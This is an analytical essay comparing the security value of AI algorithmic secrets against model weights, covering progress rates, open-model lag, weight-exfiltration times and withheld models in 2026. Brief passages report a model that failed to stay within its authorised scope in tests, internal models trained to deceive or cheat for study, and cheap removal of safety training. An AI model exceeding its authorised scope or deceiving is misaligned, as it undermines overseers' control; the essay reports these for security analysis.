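The uncertainty is large even for the field as a whole. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the time it takes compute requirements to halve is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which makes a year's lead worth 1.8 to 6.3 times the compute. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which widens the range to about 1.5 to 64 times. A lead worth 1.5 times the compute would hardly justify strict secrecy, while one worth 64 times would justify almost any precaution.

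*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Ho and colleagues' rate with Amodei's fourfold estimate and a threefold estimate drawn from the falling prices of open models. All three are close, but their agreement offers limited reassurance because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' rate is for predicting text, Amodei's is for the cost of training a model of given ability, and the third is for the price of using one.

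Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual improvements since 2017, such as better ways of normalising the numbers inside a network, saved less than half the compute. Two changes, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data, accounted for 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute as training runs get bigger, so companies with a lot of compute gain more from them than companies with little. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the 2.1-fold rate depends on extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023.

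If progress comes in a few large jumps, a year's secrets could be worth very little or far more than 2.8 times the compute. A security team cannot assume that all its methods deserve the same protection, and it cannot use the field's average rate of progress to work out which ones deserve more.

The estimate also leaves out post-training, and R1 was mainly a post-training advance. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a tenfold gain equals more than two years of progress at the usual rate. The eight-month figure may therefore understate the value of the secrets that companies have kept since 2023.

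### The main source of the lead, or the most urgent thing to protect?

Ideas could be the main source of the American lead without being the most urgent thing to secure, and vice versa, though people often combine the two claims.

The evidence that ideas are the main source of AI progress is mixed. Aschenbrenner thought that methods mattered about as much as additional compute. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains in their data to compute scaling and only 5% to 40% to algorithms. Amodei said that spending on training had risen about tenfold a year while better methods cut costs fourfold, so on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for about 62% of the combined gain. These figures describe progress over time, however, and two companies with the same number of chips could still differ entirely in their methods.

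Chips are a strong alternative explanation for the gap between countries. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours. Ho and colleagues' trends imply that useful compute for the largest models, counting both chips and methods, grew about 11-fold a year, so a lead of six and a half months corresponds to a factor of about 3.7, much less than 16. National totals are a poor guide to the compute used in individual training runs, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, but the comparison shows no sign of a large lead in methods on top of the lead in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* argues for the importance of chips in its title.

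How urgently something needs protection depends on how easily a thief can take it, whether its owner can recover the advantage, and whether protection would work. Ideas could be a minor part of the lead and still need protection first, because a spy can learn a method in a conversation but can't carry away a data centre. Even if ideas were the main source of the lead, protecting them could be a poor use of security money if competitors would find them anyway or if the precautions lost more progress than they saved.

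Amodei asked for help against the theft of secrets as the third of his three security proposals, after export controls on chips and government testing of models for national security risks. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the export controls were "the most important policy for the National Security of the United States". He also said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On that view, the American advantage in methods had already narrowed, and chips would keep the United States ahead.

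Aschenbrenner made both claims, but his case for protecting secrets first applied only for a limited time. In June 2024 he thought AGI might be three or four years away. If he was right about that, and about how many years it takes to secure weights, then by late 2026 protecting weights is as urgent as protecting secrets.

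## How long does an algorithmic insight stay secret, and what is it worth without computing power?

The argument for protecting algorithmic insights ahead of model weights assumes that secrecy would keep an insight from rivals for a useful length of time, and that a thief could put it to use. Past cases of methods spreading between laboratories give some evidence of how long secrets last, and research on the computing power behind past advances helps to show who could profit from stealing an insight.

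### How quickly methods have reappeared elsewhere

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing its method, and DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Several other laboratories also built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

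The table compares this case with five methods of network design or efficiency. Each gap is the time between a method's first public appearance and its use elsewhere, in a particular model or by a particular team. Other laboratories may have used it sooner.

| Method | First appearance | Later user elsewhere | Gap in months | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4.3 | Rivals worked it out |
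| Design of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Google DeepMind | A small academic team that came close to reproducing it | 7 at most | The team had limited public information |
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 | Google published it |
| Mixture of experts for language models | Google, January 2017 | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024 | 84 | Google published it |
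| Multi-query attention, which speeds up finished models | Google, November 2019 | StarCoder, a programming model, May 2023 | 42 | Google published it |
| Grouped-query attention, a refinement of multi-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | Google published it |

In the first two cases outsiders had little information and needed four to seven months. The published methods took between two months and seven years, so lack of knowledge did not delay them. Anyone could read about mixture of experts from 2017, but it helps most in very large models and needs software that spreads the experts efficiently over many chips. Multi-query attention barely changes the computation needed for training, but it makes models faster to use. In the original tests it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. That speed mattered more once companies were running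 large models for many customers.

The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it can include only those that rivals have already acquired. It shows that some secrets last only months, but not how many last longer.

Matching a whole model can take longer than matching a method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, to estimate that open-weight developers needed more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the model that matched it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, came out 16 months later, in July 2024. Meta needed a very large training run for this as well as good methods.

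Epoch AI suggests that the fast cases may be explained by a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company shows that something is possible and others then put serious effort into it. This would make secrets short-lived when customers can see the result, as they could with reasoning models. It would not apply to a training trick that leaves no outward trace, and the table includes no such case.

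### What Chinese laboratories have gone on publishing

Some methods spread because their inventors publish them, and Chinese companies have continued to do so since R1. In 2025 DeepSeek's researchers published a new form of sparse attention, in which a model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that it made the forward pass of training nine times faster and the backward pass six times faster.

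Chinese companies have also kept releasing weights. Epoch AI's model list includes the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 (December 2025) and GLM-5 (February 2026), and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and K2.6 (April 2026). In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). With ERNIE 4.5, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba, by contrast, now sells access to some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, without releasing the weights.

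Weights alone don't disclose a training recipe, but they save other developers a lot of work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem passes on the explanation that Chinese laboratories keep up because DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the others close the remaining gap through post-training. The account is second-hand and names no one. If it is right, much of the catching up depends on open releases that American security measures cannot affect.

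American companies can also use what DeepSeek has published, and DeepSeek itself built mostly on work from elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. Barnett cautions that even this share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

### How far the followers trail

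A common way to measure the lag between open-weight and closed models is to take the best open-weight model and find the first closed model that matched it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier in November 2025, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a single comparison is rough and an average over several models is more reliable.

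Averaged in this way, open-weight models lagged by three months in Epoch AI's figures of October 2025 and by four months in those of May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on particular skills, including about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber capabilities (October 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills in more detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a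 human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on cyber tasks. It warned against drawing conclusions about other skills, and could not tell whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

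The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* covers nine public and eight private tests. For each score threshold, usually every five percentage points, it counts the months between the first closed model to pass and the first open one. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that developers of open models train towards the public tests. Part of the difference may come from testers running open models through outside hosting companies, where faults can lower the scores. The lag was smallest around R1's release on both kinds of test and has grown since.

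| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and leading models, Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, 17 tests | 2026 | 4–6 (public), 8–10 (private) |
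| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The sources disagree about whether the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is growing or shrinking, but most put it between three and ten months. When the frontier is moving quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. By then the best closed model had reached 60, and nobody yet knew how long open-weight developers would need to reach that level.

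These figures measure how far one model trails another, which depends on compute, data, distillation and the timing of releases as well as on better methods. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. If so, training time would account for much of a four-month lag, and rivals would be working out new methods in less time than the full lag.

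### How fast catching up gets cheaper

A follower doesn't need as much compute as the leader used. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls after somebody has reached it. It can be faster than the eight-month halving, which describes how fast methods improve across the field, because a follower can use published methods, better data and the outputs of stronger models.

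The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. The team grouped models into bands of similar ability and measured how quickly training compute fell within each band. Despite the title, the median across the trends was a 16-fold fall per year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

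A LessWrong commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16 to 26× a year was reasonable or slightly high for the fall in the cost of reaching a given test score, but too high for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also argues that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a company would need to guard its methods of choosing and cleaning data at least as closely as its algorithms.

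A rate of this kind shows how long a follower with less compute has to wait. If the leader used *g* times as much compute as the follower can afford, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the delay in months is

12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute waits about nine months to catch up if algorithmic efficiency improves 20-fold a year, and ten months if it improves 16-fold. At threefold a year, the field's ordinary rate, the wait is 25 months. The faster rates fit the observed lags much better, but the uncertainty is very wide, and the ends of MIRI's interval imply waits of 5 and 40 months.

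R1 falls outside even that range. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train it, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Closing that gap in 4.3 months implies a rate of about 600-fold a year. Either the estimate for o1 is wrong or, more likely, reasoning was an unusual jump that others could repeat with little computation.

### Which ideas need a lot of compute to use

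Some advances help at any scale, while others pay off only in large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls the first kind compute-independent and the second compute-dependent. It compares techniques by their compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C_b / C_e

where C_b is the compute that the older method needs to reach a given performance and C_e is the compute that the new one needs. In the original transformer paper, the best older system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10^19 calculations to train, and the basic transformer did better with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of at least 23.

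The University of Chicago researchers estimated gains from published results in this way. They then added some of the techniques to two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured how much sooner each version reached the performance of the unmodified model. In the table, a value below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
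|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | About 1 in training, 12 times faster output | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings, which encode word order | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
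| FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | Independent | About 1, but training runs 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The largest gains came from compute-dependent techniques. A small company or criminal group that stole a compute-independent technique would save less than half of its training compute, while a thief with a large cluster could save far more by stealing something like the transformer. The two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified were also compute-dependent.

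The Chicago experiments are weaker evidence than the published results. The two models differed in size only by a factor of about two, and the compute-dependent techniques only reached break-even. The combined gain from the compute-independent techniques also fell from a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, so "independent" may be too strong a word.

### Which ideas need a lot of compute to find

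An idea can take little computing power to discover even if only a rich company can exploit it. Working from the original papers, Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. About half would have been possible on no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A similar share would have been possible with no more calculations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips.

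A quarter of the innovations used negligible computation, but some of these needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model's training among chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A rival without the chips can't easily rediscover such a technique, but it would also have less use for it.

Barnett's results suggest that export controls on chips will not stop Chinese companies from finding new methods, and that any competent team could discover many of the secrets. But discovery is getting more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed negligible computation, the computation used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

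His figures also cover only the experiments that researchers reported in the papers, so they omit failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed a method at scale. They also exclude innovations that closed companies never published. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so finding the promising ones takes larger experiments. Public evidence does not establish how far compute limits frontier research.

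Small experiments can mislead. In the Chicago results, sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed on the 50-million-weight model, so a team that tried it only at that size might have dropped it. Techniques that look bad in small tests but work at scale are the hardest for a rival with few chips to rediscover, and knowing in advance that they work would save it many large experiments.

Stealing algorithmic insights could save a company a lot of compute. Most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A stolen list of what works and what doesn't might therefore be worth more to them than any one technique.

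### What a stolen idea is worth to a company with less compute

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a full year's progress in methods is worth about 2.8 times the compute. Stealing that progress would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI doubts that copying closes a gap of this size, partly because American companies also learn from Chinese papers and models, but it makes an exception for big breakthroughs such as reasoning.

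Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes a similar view of secrets on their own. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), he argues that they are valuable because a company can use them on computing hardware to make better weights or to use its weights better, and that hardware is easier to control. A stolen idea is therefore most useful to a company or state that already has a large cluster but trails in methods. The value of stolen ideas to China would fall with tighter limits on chips and rise if it bought, smuggled or made more of them.

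### Do secrets leak, or do rivals find them anyway?

Whether better security would lengthen a lead of a few months depends on how rivals keep up. If they rely on spies, gossip and departing employees, it would. If capable teams find the same methods for themselves, security can protect a secret only for as long as rediscovery takes. A four-month head start is equivalent to about 1.4 times the compute if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. That might justify background checks but would hardly justify reorganising research.

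None of the lag measurements can settle this. MIRI's catch-up rate is based on the models that followers built, so it includes the effect of anything they stole. The lag has grown since R1, but either greater secrecy or the widening gap in compute could have caused that.

Methods that outsiders cannot observe would be better evidence of leaks than reasoning models, which could have spread quickly without any. If a rival began using an unpublished training trick of this kind within months, copying would be a likelier explanation than independent discovery. Shared mistakes or arbitrary choices could also point to copying, because teams that solve a problem independently tend to differ in both.

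The public evidence on R1, including DeepSeek's test on a model that predated o1, favours rediscovery. MiniMax and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments also suggests they are not working from complete stolen recipes, although a company could steal some methods and still have to test the rest.

The leading companies could use their own records to measure how long their secrets last. A company could list the methods it invented in a given year and kept secret, with dates, and check when each one appeared in a competitor's paper or open-weight model. Chinese laboratories publish enough to make this practical. If most of the methods had appeared within six months, the company would know that its secrets were short-lived, but not whether they had leaked. To find out, it could compare methods known to a dozen people with methods of similar difficulty and visibility known to hundreds. If the more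 widely known methods spread faster, leaks would be the likely reason, and restricting access would be worth the trouble.

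## Why do others say the weights of unreleased models are still the decisive target?

If capable teams rediscover many methods within months, keeping those methods secret delays competitors only briefly. But no competitor will ever arrive at the same trillion weights through its own research. Several writers therefore want security to focus on weights, especially those of unreleased models.

### Brundage's case for weights

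In early 2025 Brundage was responding to people he half-jokingly called "security doomers", who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from skilled state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much. He largely agreed with them about ideas. Secrets are so easy to remember and pass on that he suspected protecting most of them would not be worth it. But he thought the most important question in the end is who has the most capable weights, since secrets are useful only through hardware and better weights.

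He added that most AI hardware runs finished models rather than training new ones. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments, so his remark can be true only if it includes the hardware of cloud providers and other businesses. A stolen method is worth more to a large developer with spare chips for experiments than his argument suggests.

Like RAND, he thought weights were easier to guard because customers and staff can use a model through an interface without touching the file, so the company can treat the file like something in a deep vault. Several people would have to approve any transfer, and equipment at both ends of each cable would pass only certain kinds of data. Badly designed interfaces have let outsiders extract parts of a model, but he thought engineers could solve that problem.

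Brundage compared weights to the private keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. A thief could make billions with such a key, yet the authorities routinely keep their keys safe while the whole internet relies on them. The comparison also shows that size is not the only thing that determines how easily a secret can be protected. A private key is shorter than many algorithmic insights, but a sealed device can use it without anyone knowing it, whereas researchers have to know an insight to apply it.

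He conceded that some secrets are probably worth protecting for a while, and that many weights need no protection because the public benefits when companies release some models openly. His proposal was about which large, industry-wide security project to fund, and he chose weight security because some weights will always be worth guarding, either because they cost billions to train or because they were trained on sensitive data. The technology was not ready when he wrote, because confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it, did not yet work at the scale of a commercial model.

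### How long a model takes to leave

The time a thief needs to copy a model out over a network is

T = N × b / r

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes used to store each one and r is the rate at which data can leave. A trillion weights at two bytes each make a file of 2 terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the copy takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The table compares this with other things a thief might want, assuming 40 characters to a line of code.

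| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| An insight in three sentences | About 400 bytes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| A training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| A trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 6 days |
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| 2.8 trillion weights (the size of Kimi K3) at two bytes each | 5.6 terabytes | 65 days |

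A thief who compresses the weights loses some of the model's quality. No practical limit on transfer speed would slow the theft of an insight, or even of a whole pipeline.

To show how large a model's weights are, Brundage imagined someone writing down a trillion of them at one per second, which he said would take "hundreds of thousands of years". It would actually take about 32,000 years, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. His figure would fit a model with around ten trillion weights, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

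A copying time of 23 days helps the defender only if somebody notices the traffic, because a team in RAND's OC3 class has several months for an operation and one in OC4 has a year. A tighter limit on transfer speed could make the theft pointless even if nobody noticed. Chinese models trail American ones by an estimated six and a half months, so a copy that took that long would finish at about the time an equally good model became available elsewhere. That would require a limit of about 0.12 megabytes per second for a 2-terabyte file and about 0.03 for the compressed version.

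Whether a company can work under such limits depends on who uses the model. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 1 megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 people to receive 50 tokens per second each. That might be enough for a model used only by the company's staff, especially if most of its output stays inside the data centre. It would not be enough for ChatGPT, which has more than 760 million weekly users according to 80,000 Hours. An unreleased model is therefore easier to protect than a released one, and it is also more valuable to steal.

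Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on securing internal models. Anthropic enforces the limit across its network, while RAND's fourth security level calls for limits built into the hardware. Neither kind of limit stops someone from walking out with a disk, and a 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. Brundage therefore also wanted guards at the data centre and several people watching anyone who went near the chips.

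### Why a withheld model is different

After R1, anyone could download a substitute for a model near the public frontier, but an unreleased model has no such substitute. Competitors may not know what it can do, so they would lack the encouragement that o1-preview gave everyone working on reasoning.

The thief's head start is the time until an equally good model becomes free to download:

head start = months until the company releases the model + months open-weight developers then need to match it

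By most measurements, open-weight developers take three to ten months to match a released model. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before release and open-weight developers need another six to match it. Someone who steals it on the first day of internal use gets a ten-month lead over everyone who relies on free models, compared with six months for a theft on release day. If the company never releases the model, the lead lasts until others reach the same level without having seen it.

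Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in The Cipher Brief in 2025 for guarding unreleased models, both future products still in testing and specialised models that help a company do AI research. They said China could use a stolen model in military and cyber operations, since its armed forces already used American open models. They added that Chinese developers could use it to write training data for their next models.

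The third use Covino and Delaney described was "take and transfer", in which the thief distils the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones to get around American controls on chips. The low cost of distillation makes this plausible. DeepSeek needed only about $10,000 of chip time to create R1's training examples, and one of its smaller distilled models came close to R1 in mathematics. Even if a stolen frontier model cost a hundred times as much to run, a comparable set of examples would cost about $1 million. A thief who holds the weights can also read the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI hid from o1's users, and the developer cannot cut off the thief's access.

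Covino and Delaney also worried that Chinese hackers might learn more about the most capable American models than American officials knew. In 2025 outsiders could only guess how far internal models were ahead of public ones, but a year later the companies disclosed some information about the gap.

### What companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a model its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and other work the model does largely by itself. It was available to selected customers but not to the public. Anthropic's tests had found a large jump in its ability to attack computer systems. By August Anthropic also had a model it called only "Model 2". The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger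 "Model 2"*, 2026).

Attack Surface AI describes how OpenAI made some models available only to vetted security specialists. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

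| Model | Who could use it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff and selected customers | Large jump in offensive cyber ability |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Invited users | Same weights as the public Claude Fable 5, with fewer filters |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Anthropic's staff | Somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Cyber | Vetted security specialists | Extra training in cyber skills and fewer restrictions |
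| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Vetted security specialists | Fewer restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | A small group of testers | Public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released to the public | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

Unreleased models differ in how far ahead they are. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better for internal work, but that the improvement was much smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspected that the index understated Model 2's lead because Anthropic had built the model for internal tasks. A thief seeking general ability would gain little from Model 2 over Mythos 5, but Mythos Preview was most worth stealing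 in spring 2026, when no comparable model was public.

Other internal models are dangerous for reasons unrelated to how advanced they are. Attack Surface AI lists versions without safeguards, which companies use in safety tests, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive or cheat to study the behaviour. Some of these never go through a full evaluation because nobody plans to release them. The essay proposes "differential security", under which a company would identify every internal model that poses more risk than its best public one and protect it against at least RAND's OC4 attackers.

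That proposal is hard to apply to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore has to guard the weights as strictly where it serves Fable 5 to the public as where it runs Mythos 5 for invited users, and it can't use the low speed limits that suit an internal model.

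Safeguards trained into the weights offer little more protection. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He did not think models were then capable enough for their theft to be catastrophic.

### How exposed the weights are

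Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in that talk that most leading companies were between RAND's second and third security levels. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most of them at the end of the second level, moving into the third. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how to reach the fifth. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

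These are informed guesses and claims from unnamed sources, but they agree. Over nearly three years the companies moved up by perhaps half a security level, while their models went from GPT-4 to Mythos. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but not a serious operation by a state. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who is now research director at IAPS, told the newspaper that neither company had fully reached even that level, World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports. Anthropic conceded that it must invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, and OpenAI said protecting its models was a main priority, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Brundage's claim that companies can protect weights therefore still depends on security they have yet to build.

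In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally. He warned that theft of an advanced model could wipe out the American lead with a single click, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Copying the weights would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, but far less time at a company that doesn't limit transfer speeds. Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are known.

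A company can cut off unauthorised access to a model once it finds out, but it cannot do the same for a copy of the weights on someone else's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to reach models outside their work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, a withheld model, without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

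### Stealing a model that does AI research

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. In Situational Awareness, he imagined China stealing such a model just before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Even if China had been far behind, it could then automate its own research and erase the American lead. Both countries would race through the most dangerous period with no time to check that their systems were safe. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

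If someone stole the weights of a model that could automate AI research, they could use it to produce new algorithmic insights for as long as they had chips to run it. This would weaken the usual argument that insights have more lasting value than weights because they improve every later model. The stolen model could also adapt its insights to the thief's own hardware, which a stolen American recipe would not do.

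Withheld models may already be producing secrets of this kind. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah, although it and other American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. World Journal reports that the NSA is concerned an adversary could steal the discoveries or make them through its own research. A person can remember a mathematical discovery, so a company could lose one even if its weights were never stolen.

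It is hard to say how close models are to Aschenbrenner's scenario. Thezvi reports that on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so small differences on this test may mean little. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

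Research has sped up by less than these figures might suggest. Anthropic judged in August that its research was significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible because if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, making research about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over half the work.

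Nobody outside the company can check the estimate closely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's earlier evidence from February 2026 in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR accepted the way Anthropic had presented that evidence but recommended larger staff surveys with differently framed questions and more finely graded answer choices. It also noted that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

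A rough calculation shows when theft of such a model would matter. Suppose that it multiplies the pace of progress in methods by *s*. A thief who uses it for a year gains *s* − 1 extra years of progress. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, this is worth a multiple of

2^(1.5 × (*s* − 1))

in compute. At *s* = 1.5 the gain is about 1.7-fold. At *s* = 2 it is 2.8-fold, the same as stealing a whole year's methods, and at *s* = 3 it is eightfold.

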